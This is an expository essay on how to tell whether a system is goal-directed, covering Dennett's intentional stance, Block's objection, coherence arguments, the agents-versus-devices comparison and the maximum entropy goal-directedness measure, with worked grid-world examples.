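Some finished systems can change their behaviour when its consequences change. Engineers could build a thermostat that detects when switching on the device it controls makes the room colder, and then reverses its rule. Reinforcement learning can produce something similar if the training environments vary enough, because a fixed policy can include instructions for finding out what its actions do. Whether a trained policy responds to evidence about its own effects therefore matters more than whether it is frozen.

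### Reinforcement learners and language models

In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin asks whether artificial reinforcement learners are agents, as computer scientists routinely call them. He thinks there are several forms of agency, and that even simple reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form, because they learn to interact with their surroundings in ways that earn more reward. Those that use a model of the environment to look ahead can do something more demanding, which he thinks we can reasonably call acting for reasons.

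Butlin's distinction largely matches the one between stored values and planning. In the example with the lever and the chain, both learners were minimal agents, but only the planner could have changed its action for the reason that pellets had become bad. Beyond a single correct switch, Heyes and Dickinson would require the planner to stop pressing when pellets arrive whether or not it presses.

Language models are harder to test this way, because they can get from text information about changes that a rat would have to discover by experience. In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, a task that psychologists use to distinguish planning from reliance on stored values. The model first chooses between two options. Each option usually leads to a different place but occasionally leads to the other option's usual place, and either place may contain a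 reward. Suppose the model chooses an option, ends up in the unusual place, and finds a reward there. A learner that relies on stored values repeats the choice, because a reward followed it. A planner switches to the other option, which usually leads to the place with the reward. GPT-3 showed signs of planning, but many papers describe this task, and some of them may have been in its training data.

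A devaluation test for a current model could use a maze like the one in Arghal and colleagues' experiments. The model would first earn points by collecting keys, then read, among other news, that the shop that bought the keys had closed. Its score should be hidden from then on so that it can't learn by trial and error. A comparison model would read that a shop that bought something else had closed. If the first model collected fewer keys than the second, it would have combined what it had learned about keys with the news. The message should not tell the model to leave the keys alone, because a drop might then show only that it follows instructions.

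When Arghal and colleagues' model picked up a useless key, it may have been acting from a habit learned from the many texts and games in which keys are useful, much like the presses that remain after devaluation. Or it may have taken the key in case it was needed later. Telling the model clearly that the maze has no doors would help to separate these explanations, since a planner that used this information would leave the key where it was.

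## Goals as the best explanation of behaviour

Somebody playing chess against a computer usually predicts its next move by assuming that it wants to win. The player can't give it a devaluation test, because they can't make checkmate unattractive to it between moves. Dennett examined this way of predicting behaviour in *Intentional Systems* (1971), and over the next twenty years he developed it into a theory of what it is to have beliefs and desires.

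### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In principle, the player could predict the computer's reply by tracing the electricity through the machine after she enters her move. Dennett calls this the *physical stance*, in which we predict what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of nature, as when we expect a branch to break under snow. For a chess computer the calculation would be far too long to carry out, but only the physical stance lets us predict a breakdown.

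When we take the *design stance*, we ignore what a thing is made of and assume that it will work as designed. We can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. Someone with the chess program's code could predict its moves by following the instructions by hand, although Dennett thought that the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for this, even for the people who wrote them.

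The player is left with the *intentional stance*. She treats the computer as a rational agent, works out what information and goals it has, and asks which move would be most reasonable. This rarely identifies a single move, but it may narrow the legal moves to about half a dozen.

One person can use all three stances on the same chess computer, as its opponent, its designer and its repairer. In 1971 Dennett thought the choice between them was purely practical. In his view, whether the computer "really" has desires makes no difference to the player's predictions, and anyone who refuses to treat it as wanting to win has to "accept its checkmates".

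In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) proposes that we attribute to a system the beliefs it ought to have, given what it has been in a position to learn, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs. If a mouse can see a cat beside one hole and cheese beside another, we expect it to go to the cheese, and we don't need to know anything about its training.

Dennett uses the example of a mouse to answer an objection a behaviourist might raise, that explaining behaviour by goals only redescribes trained movements. The mouse has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose. If we move the bar an inch further away, a mouse that had learned only movements would take four steps and jab at the air, but we expect this mouse to take a fifth step.

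The behaviourist could answer that the mouse has learned to produce an effect, the bar going down. Dennett then considers a person who earns rewards for pressing the button under the longer of two pictures. If we show him two lines of equal length, with arrowheads that make one look longer, he will press the button under that one. His behaviour depends on what he believes about the lengths, so we have to consider his beliefs to predict it.

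### What makes a desire more than a manner of speaking

*True Believers* claims that a system has beliefs and desires in the full sense if the intentional stance reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to having them.

If a system has goals whenever we can predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, far too many things seem to have goals. Dennett's example is the lectern he was speaking from. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay put. But we already knew that it would, and we chose the belief and the desire to fit. The intentional stance has to predict something that we couldn't predict as easily without it.

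A thing's desires might then seem to depend on how clever the observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They wouldn't need to attribute desires to us, just as an engineer doesn't need to attribute them to a thermostat.

Dennett thinks that Martians who predicted human behaviour purely in terms of particles would be missing something. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares and correctly predict each movement of his fingers. He could have placed the order with many other movements, and the market would have responded in the same way. All these movements are ways of ordering 500 shares, but the Martians can't express this common feature in terms of particles.

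Dennett also imagines a human and a Martian competing to predict what will happen after a phone call. A woman takes a call from her husband, who is bringing his boss home within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating what happens at every junction on the way, and is baffled that the human managed it with so little information. Dennett concludes that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

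Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes this more exact with a picture of 900 dots. The dots form five black bars, but a random process has changed some of them. A dot-by-dot description takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and listing the exceptions is shorter, provided there aren't too many exceptions. With an efficient code, the list takes about 73 bits if one dot in a hundred is wrong, about 730 if a quarter are wrong, and the full 900 if half are wrong, at which point the bars have disappeared. On this account, a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anybody has thought of that description.

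A desire would be a pattern of this kind in behaviour. "She wants to be home by six" summarises many of her movements, though some don't fit. Two different summaries may fit about equally well, as when people deceive themselves. Dennett holds that there is then no further fact about what the person wants. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter criterion, under which a system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can compute the interpretation. This would exclude reading the lectern's molecules as a game of chess, because the program would have to contain the game.

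### Three beliefs and a goal

The computer scientist John McCarthy was willing to say that a thermostat has three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or all right) and one goal (that the room should be all right). In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he thought such descriptions were sometimes correct if people used them conservatively. They are easiest to make precise for a machine we understand completely, but most useful for one we hardly understand.

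Dennett agrees, but notes that nothing in the thermostat's control mechanism is specifically about heat, since the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose we give the thermostat a camera that recognises shivering people, enough geography to expect cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except heating a room, and more natural to say that its beliefs are about temperature. Dennett sees only differences of degree between the simple thermostat and us.

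In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett distinguishes animals from simple thermostats by asking whether attributing a desire unifies cases that otherwise have nothing in common. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different signals. It isn't credible that one chemical explanation covers all these cases, but "it wants food" does. In a simple thermostat, the same bending strip of metal explains every case in which the switch closes, so attributing a desire doesn't unify anything further.

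Bennett's condition usefully supplements Dennett's because it doesn't depend on how much the observer knows. An engineer and a child may differ over whether they need to talk about the thermostat's desires, but both can find out that it has only one way of responding to cold.

### A machine with every answer stored

If prediction is all that matters, two systems that would behave alike in every possible situation must have the same beliefs and desires. The philosopher Ned Block gave a famous counterexample in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In his thought experiment, programmers write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party types anything at all and the other always answers sensibly. Their machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It would converse as well as an intelligent person, but only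 by searching a list. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a view he calls *psychologism*.

The same example applies to goals. A machine with a stored move for every chess position could defend its king as persistently as one that looks ahead, and the intentional stance would predict both machines' moves equally well.

One reply is that nobody could build the conversation machine. If a user could choose among ten remarks at each of 100 turns, the machine's list would need about 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett calls this growth a combinatorial explosion, and argues that a brain of limited size must have a much more efficient way to organise what it knows. So if a versatile system meets his behavioural criterion, we can infer a good deal about how it works inside.

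Block's argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle, so the machine's size doesn't save the claim that predictability is *all there is* to having desires. Its size does mean that behaviour can still be used as evidence, because a real system that handles an enormous range of new situations can't be relying on a list. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour is itself at fault, so Block's example doesn't show that the inner processing matters.

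However, the objection still fully applies in small worlds. The simulated mouse faces only two situations, cheese on the left and cheese on the right, so a list with two entries is enough to make it behave perfectly. Many experiments on goal-directedness use worlds not much bigger than this.

### Every behaviour maximises something

Any behaviour, even that of the ball in the bowl, maximises some utility function, which is the mathematical counterpart of the lectern example. This fact became important in AI safety through *coherence arguments*.

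Someone with inconsistent preferences can be led into a guaranteed loss. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny to swap a drink for one he prefers. After three swaps he has the drink he started with and is three pence poorer. According to theorems about such losses, anyone who avoids them all acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Some people inferred that a very intelligent AI would have goals and pursue them relentlessly, because it wouldn't waste resources in this way.

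Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, accepts the theorems but not the inference. His example is a robot that just twitches. Take whatever rule determines its twitches, and define a utility function over complete histories of the robot and its surroundings:

u(history) = 1 if every twitch in the history is the one the rule prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

If the robot follows its rule, it gets a utility of 1 in every possible environment, and no other behaviour could get more. It therefore maximises expected utility perfectly, and it can't lose by the coherence theorems' standard. If a system chooses at random, we can give every history the value 0, so that everything it might do is equally good. Since a coherent system can behave in any way, coherence doesn't imply that it will behave as though it had a goal.

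The man with the drinks seemed incoherent only because we assumed he cared about which drink he had and how much money he had left. Grace compares cases like his to buying airline tickets. We pay for several flights and end up where we started with less money, but nobody thinks the airline has tricked us, because we wanted the journey. The twitching robot might likewise have specific preferences about the whole sequence of events.

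Several people have tried to show that the coherence arguments still rule out some behaviour. One critic pointed out that they do if we add a premise, such as that the system won't give away unlimited money for nothing. Others argued that a system with an arbitrary response to every possible history would need a look-up table bigger than the universe. This makes most arbitrary behaviour impossible in practice, but not all of it, since a few lines of code can make a robot twitch at random.

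Grace argues that the coherence arguments may count against some behaviour even when they don't rule it out. Suppose one part of a delivery system spends £5 on fuel to save an hour, while another part takes an extra hour to save £2. By reversing both decisions, the system would use the same amount of time and have £3 more. Corrections like this would gradually make its behaviour look like the pursuit of a few consistent goals. This is plausible for systems that people build to save time and money. But the corrections are worth making only if the system or its developer already cares about time and money. Shah argues that anyone who starts from that concern has already assumed goal-directedness.

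A forum reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, brings the dispute back to Dennett's view. It agrees with Shah that being *describable* as a maximiser means nothing. But if it *helps* you to model something as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to you. Modelling the twitching robot this way helps nobody, because we have to know the twitches before we can write down the utility function.

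One of the two main ways to build this requirement into a definition is to restrict what the utility function may depend on. If it can depend only on the cell in which a mouse ends up, it cannot encode a list of past moves. We must also exclude the function that gives every cell the same value, for instance by requiring that a goal predict the behaviour better than chance, as maximum entropy goal-directedness does. The drawback of this restriction is that some real goals depend on history. For example, a runner who wants to win without cheating cares how she reached the finishing line.

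The other way is to penalise complex utility functions. A robot that twitches a hundred times, each time in one of four directions, has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so specifying one takes 200 bits. A utility function that rewards exactly those twitches must generally contain the same 200 bits, so calling the sequence a goal doesn't shorten the description. "Reach cell 37 of 100" takes about seven bits. If that goal predicts most of a hundred moves, it describes them much more briefly than a list would, and so counts as a real pattern by Dennett's standard. The penalty still allows the runner's goal, which is only a little longer than "win". However, the length of a description depends on the language we write it in.

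### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn the comparison between Dennett's stances into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a record of a system's inputs and outputs. A *device* explanation is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* explanation consists of a utility function and the assumption that the system usually does whatever is best according to that function.

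Three of Dennett's examples compare explaining a system as a device with explaining it by its goals. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why its path is a parabola, so the device explanation is simpler. For a thermostat, the device explanation, "heat when the room is below the set temperature", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the room near the set temperature". The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, plays well without looking ahead. Described as a device, it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. There can therefore be a strong case for taking the intentional stance, which explains a system by its goals, even when the system only reacts.

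The calculation has four ingredients:

- a collection of input–output rules, each with a prior weight that says how plausible it is before we see any behaviour;
- a collection of utility functions, also with prior weights;
- a model of the environment, which determines the best action for each utility function;
- an error rate, because real agents don't always take the best action. Orseau and colleagues average over many possible rates.

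Let M_d be the probability of the observed outputs averaged over all the devices, and M_g the same average over all the agents. If we start by considering the two kinds of explanation equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

In the most general version, a rule whose shortest description is n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. This causes a problem because a program that takes any goal and works out the best action is also an input–output rule. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds little more than the length of that one program. Orseau and colleagues consider also penalising devices for computing time, but agents' planning would carry no such penalty, so everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for a goal's complexity. We can't determine the right penalties from the behaviour itself.

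#### What the grid experiments found

The experiments avoid this problem by using short lists of explanations. A yellow triangle moves in four directions through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Devices can react only to their last move and to the cell in front of them, which has six possible contents. This gives 24 situations and about 3 × 10¹⁴ fixed rules. An agent knows the whole map, and there are only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

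Orseau and colleagues moved the triangle themselves and scored both kinds of explanation. Each score is the negative natural logarithm of a probability, so lower is better, and a difference of 2.3 means that one probability is ten times the other.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
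| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the direct run to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as probable as the device explanation. For the wasteful route to the blue balloon, the ratio was nearly 100,000 to one. That balloon was hard to reach, and no simple reaction to the nearest cell would have led there.

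In the run with the change of balloon, the agent explanation did better than the device explanation only because Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent can switch goals, with a probability that falls as the run goes on. Without this assumption, the agent explanation scored 92.1, which was worse than the device explanation's score.

We should be more careful in interpreting the triangle's run along the walls. According to Orseau and colleagues, the impression that the triangle wants to avoid walls fades once we have the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". But avoiding walls was not among the four goals, so their calculation never compared that goal with the rule.

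Another limitation is that the formula only divides the probability between the two kinds of explanation, so one can get a high probability even if both are poor. For the random run, the formula gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle was a device, but assigning each direction a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.6, better than either explanation.

#### Ten moves, as an illustration

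A simplified example, not one of the published experiments, shows how the comparison works. A mouse lives in a grid of five rows of twenty cells. It makes ten moves, each in the only direction that leads towards a particular cell. We compare the hypothesis that it was heading for that cell with the hypothesis that it was moving at random.

Suppose that a goal-seeking mouse makes the best move 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four directions at random. A random pick is right one time in four, so the probability of the best move is

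0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925,

and the probability of ten such moves is 0.925¹⁰, or about 0.46. We didn't know the cell in advance, so we have to spread our prior over all 100 cells, which leaves 0.0046. A mouse that always moves at random would make these ten moves with probability 0.25¹⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. The goal explanation wins by about 4,800 to one, even after we have charged it for the choice of cell. (Orseau and colleagues define an error as a move that is never the best one. The corresponding figures would be 0.35 and 0.0035.)

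Random movement is a weak alternative to compare with a goal, though. If the path was a straight line to the right, the rule "always go right", with the same error rate, also gives the moves a probability of 0.46. There are only four such rules to choose from, so we divide by four instead of 100 and get 0.115, which is 25 times the result for the goal.

More moves in the same direction wouldn't help, so the observer has to move the cheese. Suppose the mouse stopped at the cheese, well short of the wall, and the observer now moves the cheese to where the mouse started. If the mouse then makes ten moves to the left, their probability is again 0.46 under the hypothesis that it heads for the cheese. Under the rule "always go right", each move to the left has a probability of only 0.025, so ten have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶.

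A better rule, "step towards the strongest smell", still predicts both runs. The observer could test this rule by putting a wall with a gap at one end between the mouse and the cheese. A mouse that follows the strongest smell may get stuck against the wall. The case for a goal gets stronger as the situations become more varied and each simple rule needs more exceptions.

### Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule

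We can also ask whether a system's internal states make sense as beliefs. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use a standard model of a decision problem in which some of what matters is hidden (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP). They look for an *interpretation map*, which assigns to each internal state a probability distribution over the hidden facts. When the system receives an input, the beliefs assigned to its internal state must change as Bayes' theorem requires, and its actions must be the best ones given those beliefs.

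A mouse with a counter illustrates this. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and each sniff points to the correct side 80% of the time. The counter goes up by one when a sniff points left and down by one when it points right. The mouse goes left if the count is above zero and right if it is below. We can read a count of n as the belief that the odds of "left" are 4ⁿ to 1, so counts of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and about 0.94. Each sniff that points left multiplies these odds by four, which is the correct update under Bayes' theorem.

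Now suppose the counter returns to zero after any sniff from the right. A count of 2 would then fall to 0, which represents a probability of 0.5, but by Bayes' theorem the mouse should still believe "left" with a probability of 0.8. So the counter's states can't be read as beliefs in this way, even though the mouse may often find the cheese.

These conditions exclude many interpretations but still leave more than one. We could read the first counter as belonging to a mouse that wants to *avoid* cheese and believes its nose is wrong 80% of the time. After a sniff from the left, this mouse would conclude the cheese is probably on the right and go left. Checking how reliable the sniffs are would favour the ordinary reading.

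*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) belongs to the same line of research but interprets only a system's observable behaviour, not its internal states. This makes it closer to Dennett's view and more vulnerable to Block's objection.

### Agency relative to a frame

All these methods need the observer to decide something beforehand, such as which goals to list or how much to charge for them. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They take four conditions for agency from earlier work and claim that each one depends on a choice that the system's behaviour doesn't settle:

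- **A boundary.** A person who feels her way with a stick may or may not include the stick. For a learning program, we could draw the boundary around the whole neural network or only its last few layers.
- **Being the source of its own actions.** Whether a causal test like that of Kenton and colleagues finds an agent depends on which variables the modeller includes.
- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 °C "wants" 20 °C, and a rock may want to convince everyone that it is a rock. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. Some further principle has to exclude such goals.
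- **Adaptation.** A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, so it adapts. It also gives the same output whenever the same input returns, so in another sense it doesn't.

Abel and colleagues call such a set of choices a *reference frame* and conclude that every measurement of agency is relative to one. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a proof and an exact definition of a frame to later work.

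Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but having to choose a frame doesn't make the choice arbitrary. A train has different speeds relative to the track and to the train beside it, and the speed relative to the track is more useful for working out when it will arrive. They themselves suggest that Dennett's idea could become a principle for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. The triangle that changed balloons counted as a device if a goal had to last for the whole run, and as an agent if goals could change. Both classifications are correct given their assumptions, but the triangle's actual moves were far more probable under the agent explanation that allowed a change than under either of the others.

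## Maximum entropy goal-directedness: a number for how well a goal predicts behaviour

Orseau, McGill and Legg calculated the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. MacDermott and colleagues also start from Dennett's intentional stance, but they treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and measure how much the stance helps us predict a system's behaviour. Their *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is how much better our predictions are than random guessing when we assume that the system pursues a given utility function.

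### From a causal graph to a score

For the mouse in the grid, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Draw a causal graph. The cheese's side affects the mouse's move, and the side and the move together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese.
2. Choose a decision variable (the move) and a target variable (getting the cheese), and add a utility that depends on the target. The utility is a hypothesis about the mouse, so nobody has to observe it.
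3. For every level of expected utility that some policy can reach, find the most random policy that reaches exactly that level.
4. From these policies, pick the one that best predicts what the mouse does.
5. Subtract the score of random guessing.

The third step includes every level of success so that a clumsy mouse can also count as goal-directed. For each level, it uses the most random policy that achieves it, because this adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. For example, a mouse could reach the cheese 80% of the time by going towards it with probability 0.8 on either side. It could also do so by always reaching cheese on the left and reaching cheese on the right 60% of the time. The usual measure of randomness is *entropy*, the average of −ln p over the actions, where p is an action's probability. The first policy has an entropy of 0.50 and the second 0.34, so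 we use the first. The second also assumes that the mouse prefers the left, which wanting cheese doesn't explain.

The formula for the score is

MEG(π) = max over π\* of E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π\*(D | Pa_D) − ln(1/n_D) ) ].

Here π is the policy of the system we are observing, and π\* stands for each of the most random policies in turn. D is a decision, n_D is the number of options it offers, and Pa_D is whatever directly influences it, such as the smell of the cheese. Σ sums over all the decisions in the task. E_π is the average over the situations and actions that occur when the system follows π.

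For a single decision, the most random policies all have the form

π\*(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β × E[U | d′, s]),

where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of option d in situation s, and the sum runs over all the options. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β rises the better options become more likely. Costly mistakes are therefore rarer than cheap ones, whereas the agents in the comparison with devices made mistakes at the same rate everywhere.

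### The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time

With utilities of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the formula gives the probability of moving towards the cheese as e^β / (e^β + e^−β). If β is ln 2, or about 0.69, this is 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8, which matches the mouse exactly. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. Other values of β predict the same mouse less well:

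| β | Predicted chance of moving towards the cheese | Average log-probability | Improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | −0.51 | 0.18 |
| 0.69 | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.88 | −0.53 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.98 | −0.82 | −0.13 |

At β = 2 the prediction is worse than a guess, because it gives the mouse's fairly common mistakes a probability of only 0.02.

For a mouse that always finds the cheese, the best β is infinite. The prediction is then certain and correct, so its average log-probability is 0 and the MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. A mouse that always goes left is just as predictable, but it gets the cheese only half the time, so its MEG toward cheese is zero.

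MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. On average, each choice by the 80% mouse multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by e^0.19, or about 1.2. After twenty choices, the odds have grown about 47-fold for this mouse and about a million-fold for the perfect mouse.

The score only compares a goal's predictions with chance, though. A thermostat that always switches its heater correctly would get a perfect score for the goal of keeping a room warm, even though a simple rule predicts its behaviour equally well.

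### Doubling the utilities and avoiding the cheese

Utilities of +2 and −2 describe the same preference as +1 and −1, so they should give the same score. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the perfect mouse's average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018, and the mouse would seem more strongly directed even though its preference was the same. MEG avoids this by searching over β. For the 80% mouse, doubling the utilities halves the best β from ln 2 to half of ln 2, so the product of β and the utility is unchanged and the score is still 0.19. Adding a constant to both utilities doesn't change the score either.

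Reversing the sign of the utilities doesn't change the score. A mouse that always avoids the cheese has a best β of minus infinity and scores 0.69, the same as the mouse that always finds it. A mouse that never bumps into the cheese must be responding to where the cheese is, even if it doesn't seem to want any. MacDermott and colleagues say the score measures how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. They add that giving the score a minus sign when a policy does worse than chance would distinguish the two mice.

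### The bounds, and goals on the way to other goals

MEG is never negative, because random guessing is always one of the policies we may choose in the fourth step. Its maximum is the sum of ln n_D over all decisions. A system reaches this maximum if its policy is the only optimal one, or the only worst one. The maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two options, and 10 × ln 4 = 13.9 for ten moves in four directions. We can't directly compare scores from tasks of different sizes, because a longer task gives us more evidence even if the mouse is no more determined.

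A system scores zero for any goal its decisions can't affect. If the goal concerns tomorrow's weather, every policy the mouse could follow has the same expected utility. The most random policy with that utility is random guessing, and the measure subtracts the score of random guessing, so the result is zero.

Another of their theorems concerns goals that are means to something else. Suppose a mouse ends up on the left or right square, after which a feeder delivers cheese with probability 0.9 on the right and 0.1 on the left. Someone who thinks the mouse wants cheese can work out what each square is worth to it:

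right: 0.9 × (+1) + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

left: 0.1 × (+1) + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8.

A mouse that simply likes the right square, with these two numbers as its utilities, would have the same expected utility under every policy as the mouse that wants cheese, so both hypotheses make the same predictions. In general, if a set of intermediate variables blocks every connection in the graph between the system's decisions and the target, including connections through a common cause, the system scores at least as high toward those variables as toward the target. MacDermott and colleagues call such variables *pseudo-terminal goals*, because they look like things the system wants for their own sake.

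The condition matters in the original grid, where the cheese's side influences both the mouse's move and whether the mouse gets the cheese, and this connection does not pass through the mouse's position. The perfect mouse goes left as often as right, so it has zero goal-directedness toward its own position.

This result means that a tester can look for long-term goals without waiting for the long-term outcome. If a system is directed toward some outcome next week, it must also be directed toward something tomorrow, as long as the variables the tester measures tomorrow block every connection between today's actions and next week's outcome. But a high score for tomorrow doesn't show whether the system is aiming only at tomorrow's outcome or also at a later one. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* can distinguish these cases by cutting the link between the mouse's position and the cheese and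 checking whether the mouse still adapts.

### Tasks with many steps

In a longer task, the value of a move depends on what the mouse can do afterwards. The algorithm therefore starts from the last step, where the value Q of a move is just its expected utility, and works backwards. The value of an earlier move is

Q_t = E[ U_t + (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × Q_t+1) ],

where U_t is the utility at step t and the sum runs over the possible next moves. The probability of each move is then proportional to exp(β × Q_t), as in the case of a single decision.

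The logarithm makes positions with several good continuations more valuable. At β = 1, a position with two onward moves worth 1 each contributes ln(e + e) = 1.69. If one of the moves is worth 1 and the other −10, the position contributes only 1.00. This follows from the third step of the procedure, because the most random policy more often goes to positions where it can act randomly without losing much value.

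To find the best β, the algorithm compares the expected utility of the observed system with that of the model policy. It raises β if the observed system's expected utility is higher and lowers β if it is lower. The 80% mouse has an expected utility of 0.6. A model with β = 1 gets 0.76, so the algorithm lowers β. A model with β = 0.5 gets 0.46, so the algorithm raises it. The search settles at β = ln 2, where the model also gets 0.6. Predictive accuracy has only one peak as β varies, so the search can't stop at the wrong one.

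Often we don't know which utility function to try. MEG toward a set of target variables is then the highest score that any utility function of those variables achieves. The cheese example has only three cases, because a mouse may prefer getting the cheese, prefer missing it, or be indifferent. In a larger world, the algorithm uses a neural network as the utility function and adjusts it together with β. Roughly, it raises the utility of places the real system visits more often than the model policy does, and lowers the utility of places the system visits less often. This search may stop at a function that isn't the best one, so the result is a lower bound on MEG.

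The targets must include any instructions the system receives. Suppose a robot goes left or right as it is told, and both instructions are equally common. A utility function that depends only on the side predicts its moves no better than chance, but one that gives 1 when the side matches the instruction predicts them perfectly.

### Walking along a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of the algorithm in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 × 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the top row between them is a cliff. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent an extra square up. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. For the unknown-goal score, they used a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, which could assign any pattern of utilities to the squares.

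In the first experiment, the agent followed the optimal policy but made a random move with a fixed probability at each step. The table gives five of the nine levels of randomness.

| Probability of a random move | MEG toward the actual reward | MEG toward the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

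Both scores fall almost to zero as the moves become more random, as they should. The known-reward score is surprisingly low even at 0.1, given that an agent that never moved at random scored 37.8 with one goal square. For the mouse with two options, the same randomness would only lower the score from 0.69 to 0.49.

A likely reason is the model's assumption that mistakes are rare when they lose a lot of reward. The agent moved randomly as often beside the cliff as anywhere else, and falling off loses a lot of reward. Matching the agent's low total reward therefore requires a low β, which makes the model predict far too many mistakes in ordinary moves. A utility function that penalises the cliff less heavily could predict the same behaviour much better. So an agent with a low score toward a reward may still have been pursuing that reward, but with a pattern of errors that the model doesn't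 fit.

In the second experiment, the agent always followed an optimal policy, but the goal region grew from one square to four, so the task became easier.

| Goal squares | MEG toward the actual reward | MEG toward the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The known-reward score falls by half or more, though it rises slightly between three squares and four. A mouse that always chooses the nearest of four doors illustrates why it falls. If only that door leads to cheese, the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese predicts its choice with certainty, and its MEG is ln 4 = 1.39. If a second door also leads to cheese, the hypothesis gives each of the two a probability of one half, and the score falls to ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69. With three cheese doors the score is 0.29, and with four it is zero, because the mouse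 would get cheese whichever door it chose.

The unknown-goal score stays high because the search can find a narrower goal. The mouse that always takes the nearest door is perfectly predictable if we suppose it wants that particular door, and its score remains 1.39 however many doors lead to cheese. In CliffWorld, the agent consistently headed for the nearer goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the actual reward did. But an agent that wanted to reach any goal square quickly would have taken the same path, so this doesn't mean the agent cared about the nearer squares in particular.

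With one goal square, the unknown-goal score is 34.3, lower than the known-reward score of 37.8. It should be at least as high if the network can represent the actual reward, so the gap illustrates why the unknown-goal result is only a lower bound.

### What the score depends on

The MEG score depends heavily on which variables we choose as targets. Every policy without randomness gets the maximum score toward its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would be pointless. This is the triviality problem again, and MEG avoids it only if the targets exclude the actions. The score may also be misleadingly low if we leave out the variable the system cares about. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as measuring the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides. A system may still be goal-directed when those variables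 provide no evidence of it.

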